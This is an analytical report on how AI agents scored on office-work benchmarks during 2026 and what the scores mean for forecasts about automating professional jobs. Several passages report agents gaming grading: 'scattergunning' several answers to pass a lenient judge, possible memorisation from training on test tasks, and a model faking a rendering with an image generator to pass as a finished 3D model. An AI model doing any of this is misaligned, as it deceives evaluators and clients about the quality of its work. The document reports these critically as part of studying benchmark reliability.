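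In June, Suleyman said that AI would not take over white-collar jobs within 18 months but would automate mundane tasks (Okemwa, 2026, *Microsoft AI CEO says AI will take over mundane tasks*). Okemwa treats this as a reversal, but Suleyman had little to reverse on jobs because his February prediction was about tasks. He did narrow that prediction from most or all professional tasks to mundane ones, which are a much smaller group. The June prediction is so modest that it would be surprising if it failed.

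The February prediction also treats human-level performance and full automation as the same thing, though they could happen years apart. AI performs at human level when it can do a task as well as a person. A task is fully automated when an employer lets AI do it and nobody has to redo it. A benchmark can provide some evidence of human-level performance. Full automation also requires companies to reorganise, which PwC's survey suggests most had barely begun to do in January. It requires consistent results too, because a firm that must check every answer has not fully automated the work. Human-level performance by August 2027 is much more likely than full automation by then.

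Amodei's prediction, made in an interview with the news site Axios, is the only one of the three that is plainly about jobs. It is also the hardest to refute. He said that AI *could* eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within five years. Such a warning can be reasonable even if the losses never happen, and a first year without large losses is weak evidence against it.

Still, APEX-Agents bears more directly on the warning than on the broader predictions. Its tasks resemble what a junior analyst or associate does in an hour or two, so an agent that could do them reliably could do a good part of an entry-level job, even if it were no use in meetings with clients. Whether entry-level hiring then fell by half would depend on how employers used the time saved.

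All three men lead businesses that sell AI, and those businesses benefit when customers and investors believe in rapid progress. They also see new models before the public does, so it would be a mistake to dismiss their confidence as salesmanship. Going by the deadlines alone, Altman's prediction was too early, and it's too soon to judge the other two.

### The argument from the trend

The same scores that reassured the press are a better reason to expect AI to do office work soon than the confidence of executives. Foody told TechCrunch that the agents were like an intern who gets things right a quarter of the time, up from 5 or 10% a year earlier. A bank deciding in January 2026 how many graduates to hire for 2028 needed to know what agents would be able to do in 2028, so their rate of improvement mattered more than their current scores.

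Two scores are consistent with many growth curves. Going from 5 or 10% to 24% is a gain of 14 to 19 points. If the score rose by the same number of points each year, it would be around 40% in January 2027 and would not reach 90% until 2029 or 2030. If it multiplied by the same factor each year, it would reach 58% in January 2027 if the earlier score was 10%, and an impossible 115% if it was 5%.

An S-shaped curve is more realistic, because a score can't go above 100%. One such curve assumes that the odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, grow by the same factor each year. A 24% score gives odds of 0.24 divided by 0.76, or about 0.32, which is between 2.8 and 6 times the odds for Foody's earlier figures. If the odds grew by the same factor again, the score would be between 47% and 65% in January 2027, and between 72% and 92% a year later. So even on Foody's own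 numbers, agents might take one more year to pass most of the tasks, or rather longer. The top score Mercor reported in late September 2026, on the revised test, was already above this curve's range for January 2027.

Foody's starting figure is also uncertain, because Mercor had not yet published APEX-Agents in January 2025, and the oldest model in its January 2026 results, Grok 4, came out in July 2025. But the figure is plausible. Grok 4 passed 15.2% of the tasks, and Gemini 3 Flash, released five months later, passed 24.0%. If the odds of passing a task had grown at the same rate before July 2025, the score in December 2024 would have been about 8%. This estimate is rough, since it compares models from two different companies, and another model from mid-2025 might have beaten Grok 4.

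People who make such projections assume that the kind of progress that solved earlier tasks will also solve the remaining ones. In January that was a risky assumption, because no one could tell from the scores whether the tasks that agents failed every time needed slightly better models or some ability that agents lacked altogether. The sceptics who expected progress to level off assumed that an ability was missing. They had little evidence for this, and the people extrapolating had only a year of rough figures.

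Comparing agents with interns assumes that they improve in the same way. An intern who improves gets harder assignments, learns what individual partners prefer, and starts to notice problems that nobody asked about, while agents are tested on the same tasks every time. An agent that scored 90% would be like an intern who rarely botches an assignment of an hour or two. That would be valuable to a bank and alarming to interns, but it would not make the agent equivalent to a banker.

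### Slower forecasts

A panel assembled by the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs regular surveys about AI, gave much later dates than the executives. The panel includes AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry, along with superforecasters, who have outstanding records at predicting events. The institute surveyed them between 20 April and 11 May 2026, after the first APEX-Agents results, and published the findings in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

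The panel forecast when most of its own members would agree that AGI exists, under a demanding definition. A commercially available AI system would have to outperform the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. It could cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100. If it does arrive by then, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median date was slightly earlier, 2047. These dates leave out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century, so they make it look closer than the panel thinks it is. With that chance included, the experts' forecasts imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 and a 20% chance by 2039.

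Most of the gap between Suleyman's deadline of August 2027 and the panel's median of 2050 could come from their definitions. Suleyman was talking about most tasks and an ordinary human level of performance. The panel's date is for when AI outdoes people in the last remaining occupation. Under the panel's definition, AI could outdo every banker, consultant and lawyer by 2028 and still not count as AGI because it was a mediocre diplomat or psychotherapist. The date is therefore little reassurance to people in the occupations AI masters first. The definition also concerns tasks rather than jobs.

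The panel may also be too cautious. It forecast AI's results on a benchmark from the research group METR, which measures the length of software tasks that AI can complete by how long they take skilled humans. When the survey opened, the best AI model could complete 1.5-hour tasks with 80% success. The median expert expected that to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an Anthropic model, so more than 80% of the increase that the median expert expected by the end of the year had already happened.

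The same panelists had been raising their estimates of AI's importance. On a ten-point scale of how much a technology changes society, the superforecasters' average for AI in 2040 rose from 7.50 in the summer of 2025 to 7.89 nine months later, while the experts' rose from 7.86 to 8.06. Since the panelists had just raised their forecasts, and their forecast for the year had nearly been reached by May, they may well need to raise them again. But METR tests software work, where it is often easy to check whether a program runs, and AI companies have put enormous effort into it. The panel could be badly wrong about the next year of programming and still be about right about occupations where success depends on clients, colleagues and trust.

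## How scores changed between January and November 2026

Gemini 3 Flash's record of 24% lasted about two weeks. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in early February, passed just under 30% of the tasks on the first attempt. TechCrunch's reporter, who had concluded in January that lawyers were safe for now, conceded in *Maybe AI agents can be lawyers after all* (2026) that a lot can change in a couple of weeks. By late May the top score was close to 50%. Mercor published a revised test, APEX-Agents 1.1, on 8 September, and the top score on that version had reached 84.2% by 22 November.

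| Date in 2026 | Version of the test | Leading model | Top score (Pass@1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 January | Original | Gemini 3 Flash | 24.0% |
| 6 February | Original | Claude Opus 4.6 | Just under 30% |
| Late May | Original | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.6% |
| End of July | Original | Claude Opus 5 | 43.5% |
| 8 September | 1.1 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 68.6% |
| 29 September | 1.1 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 75.5% |
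| October | 1.1 | Gemini 4 Argon | 82.4% |
| 22 November | 1.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 84.2% |

The November score has a margin of error of 4.3 points, so Gemini 4 Carbon is not clearly ahead of Gemini 4 Argon or of Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 80.1%. But all five leading models on Mercor's list scored above 77%, so the high result doesn't depend on a chance score by one model.

### Scattergunning

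The top score on the APEX-Agents leaderboard fell by six points over the summer, which should never happen on a leaderboard that keeps its old results. Mercor's *Gemini 3.5 Flash tops all APEX-Agents leaderboards* reported a score of 49.6% for Google's model. That model was still first on 9 June, when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came second with 45.0%, according to Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026). By the end of July, Mercor's *Opus 5 tops the APEX-Agents leaderboard* described Opus 5 as the "new leader" with 43.5%.

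Mercor had probably taken down Gemini 3.5 Flash's score in the meantime. In early July, Bennett and colleagues discovered that models were raising their scores by scattergunning, or giving several answers to a task that has only one. Mercor removed or withheld the scores of models that did this. Bennett and colleagues do not name the models, so the only evidence that Gemini 3.5 Flash was among them is the drop in the leading score.

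Scattergunning worked because the judge model checked only whether the right figure appeared in the answer. Suppose a task asks for a company's value based on the prices of similar companies, and the rubric requires the figure given by their median rather than their mean. An agent that picks between the two at random will pass half the time, but one that reports both figures and explains that the value depends on the method will pass every time. If a task involves three such choices, an agent that guesses will get them all right one time in eight, while one that lists every combination will still pass.

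A banker who gave a client two answers would leave the client to do the hard part. But hedging is reasonable when an assignment is ambiguous, as Bennett and colleagues acknowledge, and some of the original tasks were ambiguous. Before Mercor could fairly penalise agents for giving two answers, it had to make sure that each task had one answer that an agent could find.

The revised test has a new judge, a version of the Chinese company DeepSeek's V4 Flash model. Mercor's researchers labelled 1,407 criteria from 337 runs by hand and used an automated method to improve the judge's instructions. The judge now gives zero for any criterion that an agent tries to meet by scattergunning. The agent can still earn credit towards its mean score from the task's other criteria, but a single zero fails the task on Pass@1. Agents get a warning about this in their instructions.

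The new judge was more accurate than the average of three human graders on 354 of the labelled criteria, which the researchers had set aside for testing. It caught far more scattergunning than a judge without the new instructions, but it also had a higher false negative rate, the share of met criteria that a judge marks as failed. Its rate was 8.0%, compared with 5.3% for the other judge. The January judge's rate was 1.9%, on a different sample.

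The judge failed 8.0% of met criteria in the sample, but that rate can't be typical of the whole test. If the judge made these errors at random throughout the test, a flawless agent would lose at least one criterion on 28% of tasks with four criteria, and its overall score would be in the low seventies. Three models have since scored above 80%. Either the sample contained unusually many borderline cases, or the judge's errors are concentrated in a few tasks.

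### What else Mercor changed

According to Mercor's *APEX-Agents 1.1*, the revised test has 240 tasks, 80 for each job, in 31 worlds. By two crude measures, the tasks did not get simpler. They have an average of 3.98 criteria, almost the same as before, and the share that require a file rose from 12% to 14%.

The tasks became clearer. Mercor's experts audited them three times, twice to check that each had a single correct answer and once to check that the clues to it were fair. They put many of those clues in emails, spreadsheets and documents instead of in the task itself. An agent might have to look through old messages to learn which method its firm prefers, as a new analyst would, and it is told in its instructions that such information may be there. Mercor also examined 26,302 runs for the software packages agents tried to use, and installed every package that appeared at least 25 times.

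Bennett and colleagues write that the better specifications raised scores overall. Dropping half of the tasks could also have had a large effect. Opus 5's 43.5% on the original test means it passed about 209 of the 480 tasks. If Mercor had kept all 209, Opus 5 would have scored 87% on the remaining 240 tasks without any other change. There is no sign that Mercor chose tasks because they were easy, but it did want them to be solvable, and an audit that removes tasks with no single answer will also remove some that every agent fails.

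### How much of the rise came from the new test

No scores have come to light for January's models on the revised test, which would allow the best comparison between January and November. The closest available score is for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the successor to January's Gemini 3 Pro. *AutoSwarm* (2026) reports that it passed 38.0% of the revised banking tasks. Gemini 3 Pro passed 18.8% of the original ones. Both the model and the test changed, so these scores don't show how much each contributed to the increase.

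Opus 5 is more useful because Mercor tested it on both versions. It scored 43.5% on the original and 65.8% on version 1.1. The model was the same, so the 22.3-point difference comes from the tasks, judge, tools or settings. Scores on the original test rose 19.5 points from Gemini 3 Flash (24.0%) to Opus 5 (43.5%), and scores on version 1.1 rose 18.4 points from Opus 5 (65.8%) to Gemini 4 Carbon (84.2%). So of the 60 points between the January and November headline scores, about 22 came from changing the test and about 38 from changing the models.

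The revision multiplied Opus 5's odds of passing by about 2.5. If it had the same effect on other models, Gemini 4 Carbon would score about 68% on the original test, and Gemini 3 Flash would have scored about 44% on the revised one. Progress looks less dramatic after this adjustment. September's 75.5% becomes 55%, within the 47 to 65% range that Foody's rough figures implied for January 2027, and November's adjusted score is only slightly above that range.

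This estimate rests on only one model and may well understate how much of the rise came from newer models. Bennett and colleagues found that some older models lost more than 20% on Pass@1 to the scattergunning penalty, while newer ones generally lost nothing. If January's models hedged a lot, the revision would have raised their scores much less than it raised Opus 5's.

The testing company Artificial Analysis provides a partial check. It runs its own implementation of the test, citing the January paper. In late November, its *APEX-Agents-AA Benchmark* ranked Alibaba's Qwen4 Max first with 59.1%. Gemini 3.5 Flash was second with 47.1%, close to the 49.6% that Mercor had published, so the two scales seem to be similar. Gemini 4 Carbon was not in the top three, most likely because Artificial Analysis had not tested it. The 59.1% is therefore a minimum for what the best models could do in that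 set-up, although if Artificial Analysis kept the original grading, its test also rewards hedging.

Scores for the separate jobs are easier to misread because Mercor's page for the benchmark uses the mean score, not Pass@1, as its main ranking measure. In early September, the page listed GPT-6 Astra at 67.9% in law, which may not be comparable with January's best law Pass@1 of 25.9%. It also listed Fable 5 at 53.2% in banking, compared with a Pass@1 of 47.7% in June.

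Mercor's July announcement, *Grok 4.5 and GPT-5.6 land on APEX*, has the same problem. It lists scores for GPT-5.6 Sol of 60.2% in law, 59.5% in consulting and 42.3% in banking. These average 54%, but the overall Pass@1 it gives is 37.7%. The scores by job must use a different measure, and the September ones almost certainly do too. If so, GPT-6 Astra met about two-thirds of the criteria on an average law task, which is much less impressive than completing two-thirds of the tasks.

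### Consistency

In September, GPT-6 Astra passed 56.3% of the version 1.1 tasks on all four attempts, the highest Pass^4 of any model. In January, Gemini 3 Flash had the best result for consistency, passing 13.4% of tasks on all eight attempts (Pass^8). Passing eight times is harder than passing four, but Gemini 3 Flash's Pass^4 could not have been higher than its Pass@1 of 24.0%. Consistency therefore more than doubled, though the clearer tasks must account for some of the increase.

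Over four attempts at each task, GPT-6 Astra gave at least one faulty answer on 44% of the tasks. It also had a lower Pass@4 than other models with a similar Pass@1, so it could do fewer tasks but was more dependable on the ones it could do. The higher scores since September don't show how consistent the newest models are, because a Pass@1 of 84.2% over four runs is compatible with a Pass^4 anywhere from 37% to 84%.

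On the original test in July, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 28% of the tasks on all four attempts and failed 51% on all four, leaving only 99 of the 480 with mixed results. Gemini 3 Flash had shown the same pattern in January. Bennett and colleagues found a wider gap between Pass@4 and Pass^4 on version 1.1, which means that the outcome of more tasks now depends on what the agent happens to do in a particular run.

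A model's result often depended on whether it read the messages. Some models found the relevant email in one run and didn't look for it in the next. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash searched communications in 93.1% of its runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 did so in about 15%. When Kimi K3 did search, its Pass@1 was 29.7% higher at the level of individual tasks, and Fable 5.1's gain was 24.3%. This is stronger evidence than anything in the January data for Foody's view that agents fail because they don't track down information. But it isn't independent evidence, because Mercor had deliberately put the deciding details in the messages.

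### The choice of agent software

In January, Brand and Burnham suspected that Mercor's software was limiting the models' performance. *Is Bash All You Need?* (Mak, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) tested a closely related idea on all 480 original tasks. The researchers, most of them at Microsoft, gave Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 different ways to work with the same files. In one set-up, the agent had a fixed set of tools, such as functions for reading a spreadsheet or editing a document. In another, it had only a shell, a text interface for running commands and writing its own short programs.

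| Set-up | Opus 4.8 (Pass@1) | GPT-5.5 (Pass@1) | Opus 4.8, tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed menu of tools | 24.2% | 23.3% | 397,000 |
| Shell and menu together | 29.8% | 29.6% | 396,000 |
| Shell alone | 30.0% | 28.3% | 215,000 |
| Programs that can use only the menu | 22.3% | 20.6% | 337,000 |

The shell raised APEX-Agents scores by five or six points, so Brand and Burnham were right about the direction of the effect. It also roughly halved the number of tokens used. The shell helped much more on another benchmark, TheAgentCompany, where it raised Opus 4.8's pass rate from 24% to 51%. Mak and colleagues suggest that a shell is more useful for coding and moving between applications than for the professional reasoning that APEX-Agents requires.

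Mercor's own score for Opus 4.8 was 42.5%, far above any of these, but it is not directly comparable because Mercor ran the model at its maximum reasoning level and Mak and colleagues ran it at the default. A company that used Opus 4.8 with a fixed menu and default settings in June would have seen about the same pass rate as January's headline score, and could easily have concluded that nothing had improved.

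Extra reasoning brings smaller gains once a model is already doing a lot of it. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 37.7% to 39.8% at its maximum setting and 40.0% in a "pro" mode, using 2.4 to 5 times as many tokens. Splitting the work among several agents may also help. One such system, AutoSwarm, passed 41.25% of the revised banking tasks, compared with 35.3% for GPT-5.6 Luna in Mercor's results. With only 80 tasks, however, a six-point gap could be due to chance.

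Changes in agent software probably explain little of the rise on the original test, because Mercor used the same basic loop of reasoning and tool use in June as in January. Newer models also didn't improve simply by using more tokens. Fable 5 scored 45.0% with about 924,000 tokens a task, while Gemini 3 Flash had scored 24.0% with 5.3 million. Software changes more plausibly explain part of the 22-point jump between versions of the test, since version 1.1 has new agent software as well as better tools. Mercor warns that scores from different revisions of that software may not be comparable.

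### Training towards the test

Developers could also have trained their models on the tasks. On its page for the benchmark, Mercor describes the entire dataset as open but later claims that the full set of tasks stays private to prevent training. The revised tasks are in fact as open to download as the original ones were, and outsiders can't check whether a developer has obeyed the ban on training.

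Mercor and a company called Trajectory Labs ran a training method of this kind on APEX-Agents with GPT-OSS-120B, one of the two weakest models in January. Its pass rate rose from 5% to 25%, according to a Mercor post that Backlist (2026) reproduced. A 25% pass rate would have led the January table. Mercor didn't specify in the post whether the model had practised on the tasks used to measure its progress. If it had, some of the gain may be memorisation.

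A developer can also prepare for the test without breaking the rules. Mercor licenses other expert-written tasks, which it advertises as ready for training. Training on them might teach a model to search an inbox before building a valuation, a skill that would be useful at a bank too. But the model may also learn habits that help only with Mercor's tasks, such as wording answers the way Mercor's experts prefer.

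Researchers can tell these apart by giving the models new tasks. On GDPval, OpenAI's test of office tasks, leading models score 10 to 18 points lower on Mercor's newly written tasks than on the public ones, though the new tasks may just be harder. A similar gap on APEX-Agents would still leave Gemini 4 Carbon far above January's scores.

### Evidence of real improvement

Agents later passed many of the tasks they had failed every time in January, which suggests that the January result did not show a lasting limit. Gemini 3 Flash passed 176 of the original 480 tasks at least once in eight attempts. In June, Fable 5 passed 246 in only four attempts, so it must have passed at least 70 tasks that Gemini 3 Flash had failed eight times in a row. Its successes included eight tasks that no other model had ever passed, all in law, on subjects such as corporate tax, securities and consumer protection.

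Individual developers' models also improved. Scores for Anthropic's Opus models rose from about 18% to 42.5% on the original test in roughly six months, according to Mercor's *Claude Opus 4.8 tops APEX-SWE, places 2nd on APEX-Agents*. xAI's score more than doubled in a year, from 15.2% for Grok 4 to 34.2% for Grok 4.5. Grok 4.5 still completed only 25.4% of the law tasks, but it met 52.2% of their criteria on average, so it often did a good part of a legal assignment without getting all of it right.

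Hedging or training on the test may have affected some of the scores in these comparisons, but training can't explain the older results in *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026). Barton gave models simplified versions of tasks from Mercor's recent accounting benchmark. GPT-4o, from 2024, scored close to 0%. OpenAI's o3 passed the human average of about 37% in spring 2025, and GPT-5 reached about 69% that summer. All three models were too old to have trained on the tasks. Opus 5 and other leading 2026 models scored at or near 100%. The study covered only four accounting tasks, so the exact percentages matter less than the rise.

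Models also improved on METR's measurements, which Mercor's changes to its tasks and judge could not have affected. METR tracks time horizons, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model completes half the time. In November 2026, it reported that these were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they would have grown about sevenfold between January and November. The longest was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

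But METR's tasks are largely software tasks, and progress on office work seems to have come later. The APEX-Agents tasks take a professional about 1.8 hours on average, and the top score on the original test reached 50% only in late May 2026. If software horizons were already doubling at the recent rate in 2025, they would have passed 1.8 hours around June 2025. The comparison is rough, because Mercor's experts could make their tasks harder by trying them on AI agents first, but it suggests that agents took most of a year longer to do as well on these office tasks as on software tasks of the same length.

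## What other tests of office work show

Agents also improved rapidly on other tests of office work in 2026, so the January verdict is out of date for those tests too. But on most of them, the best agents score far below the 84% reached on APEX-Agents. Top scores in the second half of the year range from under 20% to 88%, and much of that spread comes from differences in how the tests are designed.

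Among these tests, AI looks best on *GDPval*, which Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) created for OpenAI. It consists of tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. Each task ends in a single deliverable, such as a price quotation in a spreadsheet. In October 2025, *GDPval* found that the best models were already approaching experts in the quality of their work.

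*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, had a very different result in the same month. It tested agents on 240 projects that professionals had already completed, most of them through the freelance platform Upwork. The agents received the original brief and files, and the best one, Manus, produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects.

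In *Agents' Last Exam*, Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) at the University of California, Berkeley, asked more than 250 experts for past projects that had taken days or weeks. Harvey LAB tests only legal work. Lawyers wrote its 1,749 tasks, which cover 24 practice areas and end in finished documents such as memos and redlines (contracts marked up with proposed changes). The newest test, ORGWorld (December 2026), puts agents through simulated nine-hour workdays.

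| Test | What counts as success | Earlier top score | Latest top score found |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Experts rate the work at least as good as a professional's | 74% (February 2026) | 88.3% (November 2026, public tasks, run by Mercor) |
| Remote Labor Index | A reasonable client would accept the work | 2.5% (October 2025) | 15.8% (July 2026) |
| Agents' Last Exam | Full marks, mostly from automatic checks | 24.0% (June 2026) | 45.9% (late 2026, revised tasks) |
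| Harvey LAB | Finished legal documents pass grading | – | 27.4% (November 2026) |
| ORGWorld | Agents solve the problems of a simulated workday | – | 69.6% (December 2026) |

Part of the rise on the Remote Labor Index comes from giving agents more time, money and support. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* gives the original spending limit as $30 a project, and Brand and Burnham report that the first agents had only an hour. By July 2026 agents had up to 24 hours and more than 30 professional applications, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. A second agent also criticised each draft as a demanding client would. The spending limit was $50 a project, or $150 for Claude Fable 5, whose tokens cost more.

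Better conditions can't be the whole explanation, because Claude Opus 4.5 had already received more time and software and still scored only about 4%. Fable 5 scored 15.8%, nearly twice Opus 4.8's 8.3%, though its larger budget may have helped. Early reports put Fable 5's score at 16.1% because US export controls had interrupted its evaluation after 218 of the 240 projects, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report. The early score corresponds to 35 of 218 projects and the final score to 38 of 240, so Fable 5 apparently completed three of the last 22.

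Agents' Last Exam changed its tasks during the year, as Mercor's APEX-Agents did. GPT-5.5 led in June with 24.0%, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 30.6% on the same 152 tasks in July (Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly*, 2026). Claude Opus 5.5 later scored 38.2% on a slightly smaller set (Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam*). On the revised set of 122 tasks, Gemini 4 Carbon led with 45.9% and Opus 5.5 scored 43.4% (Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*). The revision raised Opus 5.5's score by five points and GPT-6 Astra's by eight, but GPT-5.6 Sol stayed at about 30%, so most of the rise since June comes from newer models.

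### How strict the grading is

In GDPval's original grading, experts compare an AI's deliverable with a professional's and choose the better one or call a tie. GPT-5.2 Pro reached the 74% in February by winning 60% of its comparisons and tying 14%. Two equally good professionals would each score 50% if the experts never called a tie. By this measure AI was doing better than the professionals, while the best agent on APEX-Agents at the time passed only 30% of the tasks.

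These results are compatible because the two tests are graded differently. On GDPval, an agent's report can contain an error and still beat a human report that is worse written or also has errors. On APEX-Agents, an agent fails a task if it misses one criterion, however good the rest of its work is. Brand and Burnham add that they don't know whether the GDPval experts judged the work as a paying customer would or were swayed by how it looked. The 88.3% is even harder to interpret because Mercor ran the public tasks itself and doesn't give a grading method on its leaderboard.

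The Remote Labor Index also compares the AI's work with a professional's, but its standard is whether a reasonable client would accept the work as what they commissioned. Three people evaluate each project, and the majority decides. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed rubrics but dropped them because a deliverable could satisfy the rubric and still fall below professional standards. This happened mainly with work like design, where it is hard to write down everything that makes the work good. A rubric is adequate for checking a price-earnings ratio. A legal memo falls somewhere between that and design, since an agent could include every required point and still write something that no partner would send to a client.

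An MIT study from April 2026 found that AI mostly produced minimally sufficient work. Such work passes a test that requires only usable output but fails one that requires what a good professional would have delivered, so two tests could give the same outputs very different scores and both be correct.

Scores also depend on who does the grading. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it until it matched human verdicts on older models, but it then badly overrated newer ones. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.25% for human graders, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.33%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a rendering of a bathroom, when the actual 3D model was crude and untextured. To notice this, a judge would have to open the 3D model in the right software, which AI agents are still poor at using.

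APEX-Agents also relies on a judge model, which Mercor tuned before the current leaders, from Google's Gemini 4 family, appeared on its leaderboard. The criteria are mostly specific facts, which are much easier to check than a 3D model, so the scores are unlikely to be inflated by anything like this much. Mercor could confirm this by having people grade a sample of the November runs.

### What the agent has to produce

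It would be natural to blame the low scores on the length of the tasks. The average project in the Remote Labor Index took a professional 28.9 hours, compared with about two hours for a task in APEX-Agents. But GDPval tasks average seven hours, and agents have done better on those than on APEX-Agents. (The seven hours are a little misleading, because a few long tasks pull up the average. The median for the public tasks is 2.34 hours, according to *Joules-to-GDP* (2026).)

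The Center for AI Safety also checked whether project length mattered within the Remote Labor Index and found that agents did no worse on projects that had taken people longer. Agents couldn't do some work that a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing music, but they took only minutes to finish some digital art and coding that would have taken a person hours. METR's time horizons work well for software but don't describe this kind of work.

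The type of output explains more, because most projects in the Remote Labor Index produce visual or audio work, such as a floor plan, an animated advertisement or a 3D model of a ring. In the first evaluation, 45.6% of the AI deliverables had quality problems and 35.7% were incomplete, including videos that lasted 8 seconds when the client wanted 8 minutes. The few successes included audio editing, logos, report writing and code for interactive charts. A score of 15.8% on this mix of projects is poor evidence of how well AI would do the work of analysts and lawyers, who mostly produce text and numbers.

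Still, agents have trouble with some ordinary office files. In MBABench 2.0, another test that Snorkel AI lists, agents build financial models in spreadsheets. GPT-6 Astra has the best result, 15.8%. By contrast, many banking tasks in APEX-Agents require only one number from a finished model.

Agents' Last Exam includes tasks such as turning a company's annual filing into a structured set of accounts and laying out a circuit board. Graphical software is the main tool for about a third of the public tasks, but agents tended to write scripts instead. Sun and colleagues traced about three-quarters of the failures of one agent, Claude Code running Opus 4.7, to misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach. They conclude that it lacked specialist knowledge more than the ability to carry out a plan.

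Sun and colleagues also sorted the tasks by difficulty. In June GPT-5.5 passed 38.1% of the easiest group and none of the 38 hardest tasks. No agent passed more than one of those 38, and the average pass rate on them was below 1%. A top score depends heavily on which tasks a test includes. If Sun and colleagues had published only the 38 hardest, they could have reported that AI could do almost none of the work. Later results don't give separate scores for the hardest tasks, so it is unclear how much agents have improved on them.

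### One model on nine tests

Following one model across several tests is better than comparing each test's top score, because top scores reflect differences between models as well as between tests. Google's Gemini 4 Argon is a good choice because Mercor and Snorkel AI have both tested it widely.

| Test | Type of work | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval, public tasks | Single deliverables in 44 occupations | 85.9% |
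| APEX-Agents 1.1 | Banking, consulting and law, mostly written replies | 82.4% |
| GDPval, extended by Mercor | New tasks in the style of GDPval | 76.4% |
| APEX-Accounting | Tasks in accounting software, spreadsheets and PDFs | 71.5% |
| SnorkelLegal | Legal work involving evidence and procedure | 46.0% |
| Agents' Last Exam v1.1 | Long professional projects | 40.2% |
| Harvey LAB | Finished legal documents | 27.4% |
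| WorkplaceAgents | Deliverables for the workplace | 21.2% |
| SnorkelRevOps | Keeping a company's sales systems and records in order | 18.4% |

The scores don't all use the same measure, but that can't explain a range as wide as 18% to 86%. The result depends heavily on the choice of test, so no single score can be taken as the share of office work that AI can do.

The sharpest contrast is between APEX-Agents and Harvey LAB. In the same month, Mercor listed Gemini 4 Argon at 82.4% on APEX-Agents and 27.4% on Harvey LAB, both at the same reasoning setting. Harvey LAB is all law and APEX-Agents is only one-third law, but that difference can't explain the whole gap. Even if the model had passed every banking and consulting task in APEX-Agents, it would have needed to pass 47% of the law tasks to reach 82.4% overall. Its scores on the two tests' law tasks therefore differ by at least about 20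 points.

The most likely reason is that a finished memo gives an agent many more chances to make a mistake. An APEX-Agents task has about four criteria. If an agent has a 95% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others, it will meet all four 81% of the time. If a memo has 25 requirements of the same difficulty, the agent will meet all of them only 28% of the time. These percentages are close to Gemini 4 Argon's two scores.

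This is only an illustration, and it assumes that Harvey LAB also fails a document for a single fault. In practice, an agent that misunderstands a case will get many points wrong at once. But the illustration shows that 82.4% and 27.4% could describe the same level of skill. A law firm using such an agent might find that most of each memo was right, but that most memos contained something a lawyer had to fix.

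Scores on Agents' Last Exam follow this pattern. Gemini 4 Carbon passed 45.9% of the tasks but earned an average of 77.4% of the marks.

### Colleagues, clutter and whole days

In most of these tests, experts build the setting around the task. *WorkWorlds* (2026) compares this with an interview case, which is designed to contain what the candidate needs. An employee, by contrast, joins a company that existed long before the assignment and has to work out which of its records matter. When *WorkWorlds* gave agents everything an employee could see instead of the material experts had prepared, the share of criteria they met fell from 76.7% to 68.0%.

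Even a modest drop on each criterion adds up over a task. With four independent criteria, the agent would go from completing about 35% of tasks to about 21%. The worlds in APEX-Agents contain some clutter, and each serves several tasks, so its scores probably include part of this effect. GDPval's scores do not, because an agent receives only the files it needs, typically just one in the public tasks.

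AA-Briefcase, from Artificial Analysis, goes much further in this direction. Its projects represent several weeks of work, and agents must piece together facts from thousands of chat threads, emails, meeting transcripts and data exports. Claude Fable 5 ranked first but met every criterion on only 3% of the tasks, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*. The same model had passed 45.0% of the original APEX-Agents tasks in June. On 31 of the 91 tasks in AA-Briefcase, no model met even half of the criteria.

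These tests still treat each assignment separately. *MiniCorp* (2026) criticises GDPval and APEX-Agents for this, because in a company that runs from day to day, what an agent does in one task would affect later ones. The agent also has nobody to talk to. The Remote Labor Index excludes projects that involve working with a client or a team, such as tutoring and project management, so even an agent that scored 100% might be poor at such work.

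ORGWorld adds colleagues and events that change during the day. Thirteen of the 18 models solved fewer than 20% of the problems, but Claude Fable 5.2 solved 69.6% and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, which suggests that extra realism does not always lower scores. These two results are the best evidence so far that some agents can do more than isolated assignments, and they seriously challenge the January view.

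ORGWorld also separates models that score similarly on APEX-Agents. Gemini 4 Carbon scored four points higher than Fable 5.2 on APEX-Agents but 14 points lower on ORGWorld. An employer who chose an agent by its APEX-Agents score could easily pick the wrong one for work that lasts all day. A single set of results can't show whether Fable 5.2's lead would hold in a different simulated company.

### New tasks for GDPval

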